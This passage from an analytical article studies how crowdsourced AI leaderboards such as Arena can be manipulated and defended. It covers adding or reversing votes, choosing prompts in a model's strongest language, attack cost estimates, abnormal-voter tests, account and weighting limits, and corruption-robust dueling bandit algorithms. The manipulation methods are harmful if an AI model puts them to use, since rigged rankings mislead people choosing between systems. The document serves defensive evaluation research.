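An attacker who could choose both the pair of models and the result would need even fewer votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that adding nine votes or reversing three changed the leader in a set of 57,477 Arena votes.

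Another dataset, Vision Arena, is classed as robust to added votes because adding 5% more did not change its leader, but reversing 25 votes did. Reversing a vote is the same as deleting it and adding its opposite, so about 50 well-chosen additions should have been enough to change the leader. The robust label probably reflects a limit of the search method.

### Prompts that favour one system

A voter can also favour a model while judging every answer honestly, by asking only the kinds of question that model handles best. Fleisig and colleagues identified the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 comparisons in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places, and some moved with as few as 500 added prompts. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics raised models by up to 14 places. Combining the method with extra copies of other models lifted one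 model by 45 places.

As in the nomination experiment, these gains are probably overestimated because the added comparisons were copies of stored ones. A language needed only 20 stored comparisons to qualify, and with 55 models, the average model appears in fewer than one of those 20. Picking each model's best language therefore often means picking a lucky result and copying it many times. Fleisig and colleagues' regression is consistent with this, since gains tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer comparisons.

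### What stored votes leave out

None of these studies tried to move the live ranking. A replay has no bot protection, account limits or filter for repeated prompts, so an attack on the real site would probably take more effort. In a note to the 2025 study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard this way.

Fleisig and colleagues' main results also assume that the attacker always recognises the models. When Min and colleagues made half the comparisons unrecognisable, the gain from voting on any pair fell from about ten places to between four and six. Honest votes arriving at the same time made less difference, and with 100,000 of them the gain was still eight to ten places.

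Arena's reweighting could make an attack easier, because it also gives dishonest votes on rarely compared pairs more weight.

### Tests for abnormal voters

LMSYS proposed in 2024 to compare each voter with earlier voters on the same pairs. If only 10% of the earlier voters made the same choice, the vote gets a value p of about 0.1. The test adds up −2 ln p over a person's votes and checks the total at five random moments within the first 100 votes. Someone whose first ten votes each have p = 0.1 reaches a total of 46. If the test may flag at most 10% of honest voters, the limit for ten votes is 35, so a check after ten votes would flag this person.

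In a trial at that setting, the test flagged 13 of 25 abnormal voters, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and one of 25 ordinary voters. Its true positive rate was therefore 52%. LMSYS reports 90%, which is roughly the share of flagged voters who were abnormal (13 of 14).

Losing 4% of honest voters would add about 4% to the number of votes a site must collect. Bias is the larger problem, because if 1% of all voters were abnormal, about 88% of the people flagged would be honest, and many of them might just have unusual tastes.

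The trial also gives little evidence about deliberate attacks, because its participants were selected for their odd prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that a similar test catches attackers who vote at random when the system they are targeting isn't in the comparison, but misses those who vote according to the public ranking. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose some of the attackers who follow the ranking, but would give readers less accurate scores. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 points would make a score based on 10,000 votes only as accurate as one based on 5,000.

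Min and colleagues tried discarding suspicious votes instead of suspicious people. Their filter removes any new vote against a model whose chance of winning, based on current scores, is above a set threshold. With the threshold at 70%, the attacker still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. That setting would also seriously distort honest data by deleting every upset between models more than 147 points apart, so the stronger model would appear to win every time.

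### Accounts, limits and voter weights

If an attack needs N actions and each account allows m, Huang, Nasr and colleagues put its cost at

(N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of recognising the models

The estimated total cost is $440 or less with no defences. Requiring accounts raises the first term, and a bot-blocking test at every vote raises the second.

Limiting how many comparisons each account can see prevents manipulation better than limiting how many votes it can cast. In one simulation, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts if each could see 100 comparisons, but only 32 if each could see any number and cast 100 votes. Users in the same data cast 3.5 votes on average, so either limit would probably affect few honest people.

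Requiring accounts means that a site must collect more honest votes. If one visitor in five logged in and only their votes counted, the site would have to collect 47,500 votes to get the 9,500 needed to confirm a ten-point lead. People who log in may also have different tastes from those who don't. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) proposes a compromise: only verified voters affect the official ranking, and everyone else can use a separate one. But accounts are often easy to create, and a rich attacker could hire real people to vote.

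A site can also limit the total weight of each person's votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote once and 100 people vote 20 times each. Without a limit, each frequent voter has 0.67% of the total weight. If nobody can count for more than five votes, that share falls to 0.33%, and the 3,000 votes carry as much information as 2,000 equally weighted ones. If everyone counts the same, the share is 0.09%, and the votes carry as much information as about 1,200 equally weighted ones. These information estimates assume that one person's votes are independent. The more alike a person's tastes make those votes, the less information the limit loses.

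Leaderboards can also wait to announce a change of order until one model's whole confidence interval is above the other's. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that an attacker needed about 13 times as many changes, on average, to meet this standard as to reverse the two models' scores. The standard also requires about 1.7 times as many honest votes as an ordinary test with 80% power.

### A fixed mix of prompts

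Honest votes on selected prompts pass every test for abnormal voting. The direct remedy is to give each kind of prompt a fixed weight. If Hungarian prompts have a weight of 0.1%, adding thousands more can change only 0.1% of the result.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting groups of prompts evenly, which could make manipulation easier. With 40 languages, Hungarian would count for 2.5% of the total, and a small number of votes could control that share. Even weights also make honest votes less informative. If 9,000 of 10,000 votes are on one kind of prompt and 1,000 on another, weighting the two kinds equally makes the result only as precise as 3,600 votes would. Weights that match the site's usual mix lose almost no precision, but somebody has to update them when honest use changes. They also work only for categories the site has thought to separate.

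### Adaptive designs and false results

Many adaptive designs stop comparing a pair once the result seems clear, so a few early votes can decide it. In the e-process that stakes half its capital each time, eight false votes at the start multiply the capital by 25.6, past the threshold of 20. A design that then drops the losing system may permanently discard the better one. In a fixed design with 9,500 comparisons of the pair, eight false votes would shift the win rate by about 0.04 percentage points. Reducing the stake to 2.9%, the best stake for a ten-point lead, would raise the number of consecutive wins an attacker needs to 106.

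*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes the same weakness in ordinary bandit algorithms. Over T rounds, corrupting a number of early results proportional to ln T can be enough to make the algorithm eliminate the best option.

If at most C results are false, they can shift the share of wins in n comparisons by at most C/n. A design can protect itself by adding C/n to its margin of error. False results may also have hidden part of the true gap g, so the gap has to cover C/n twice. For 80% power at a 5% error rate, this gives

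g = 1.4/√n + 2C/n

| False results tolerated | Comparisons needed for a ten-point lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 12,100 |
| 100 | 31,000 |
| 1,000 | 180,000 |

For large C, the number approaches 2C/g, or about 140 comparisons for each false one.

The amount of corruption, C, is usually unknown, so Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel. The fast copies handle most rounds, while the slow ones handle few and so receive little of the corruption. For example, a copy that handles a random 1% of rounds will receive about one of 100 false results. When a slow copy eliminates an option, the faster copies must drop it too. The regret bound grows in proportion to C, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable for any algorithm that does nearly as well as possible on honest data.

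Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, gave an algorithm for pairwise comparisons that doesn't need to know C. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, later improved the guarantee for fields with a Condorcet winner. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) sets the two regret bounds side by side. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

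K²C/Δ + Σ K²/Δᵢ² for Agarwal and colleagues

C + Σ 1/Δᵢ + √K for Saha and Gaillard

where Δᵢ is the best system's gap over system i and Δ is the smallest of these gaps. With ten systems and a smallest gap of ten rating points, each false result adds about 7,000 to the first bound and 1 to the second. A regret of 1 is equivalent to about 70 comparisons between the best system and a rival ten points behind.

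Saha and Gaillard's guarantee is most useful when C, the amount of corruption in the votes, grows more slowly than the total number of comparisons. If 1% of all votes are dishonest, C grows in proportion to that total, and the algorithm could favour a system several points below the best indefinitely without violating the guarantee.

Much of this theory assumes an attacker who sees every possible result in advance. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) instead studies one who can alter only the results of pairs the algorithm has already chosen, which is closer to what a dishonest voter can do. A leaderboard can limit the damage from early false votes by continuing to compare pairs it has already settled. If it reserves 10% of comparisons for those settled pairs, settling the rest takes about 11% more comparisons in total.
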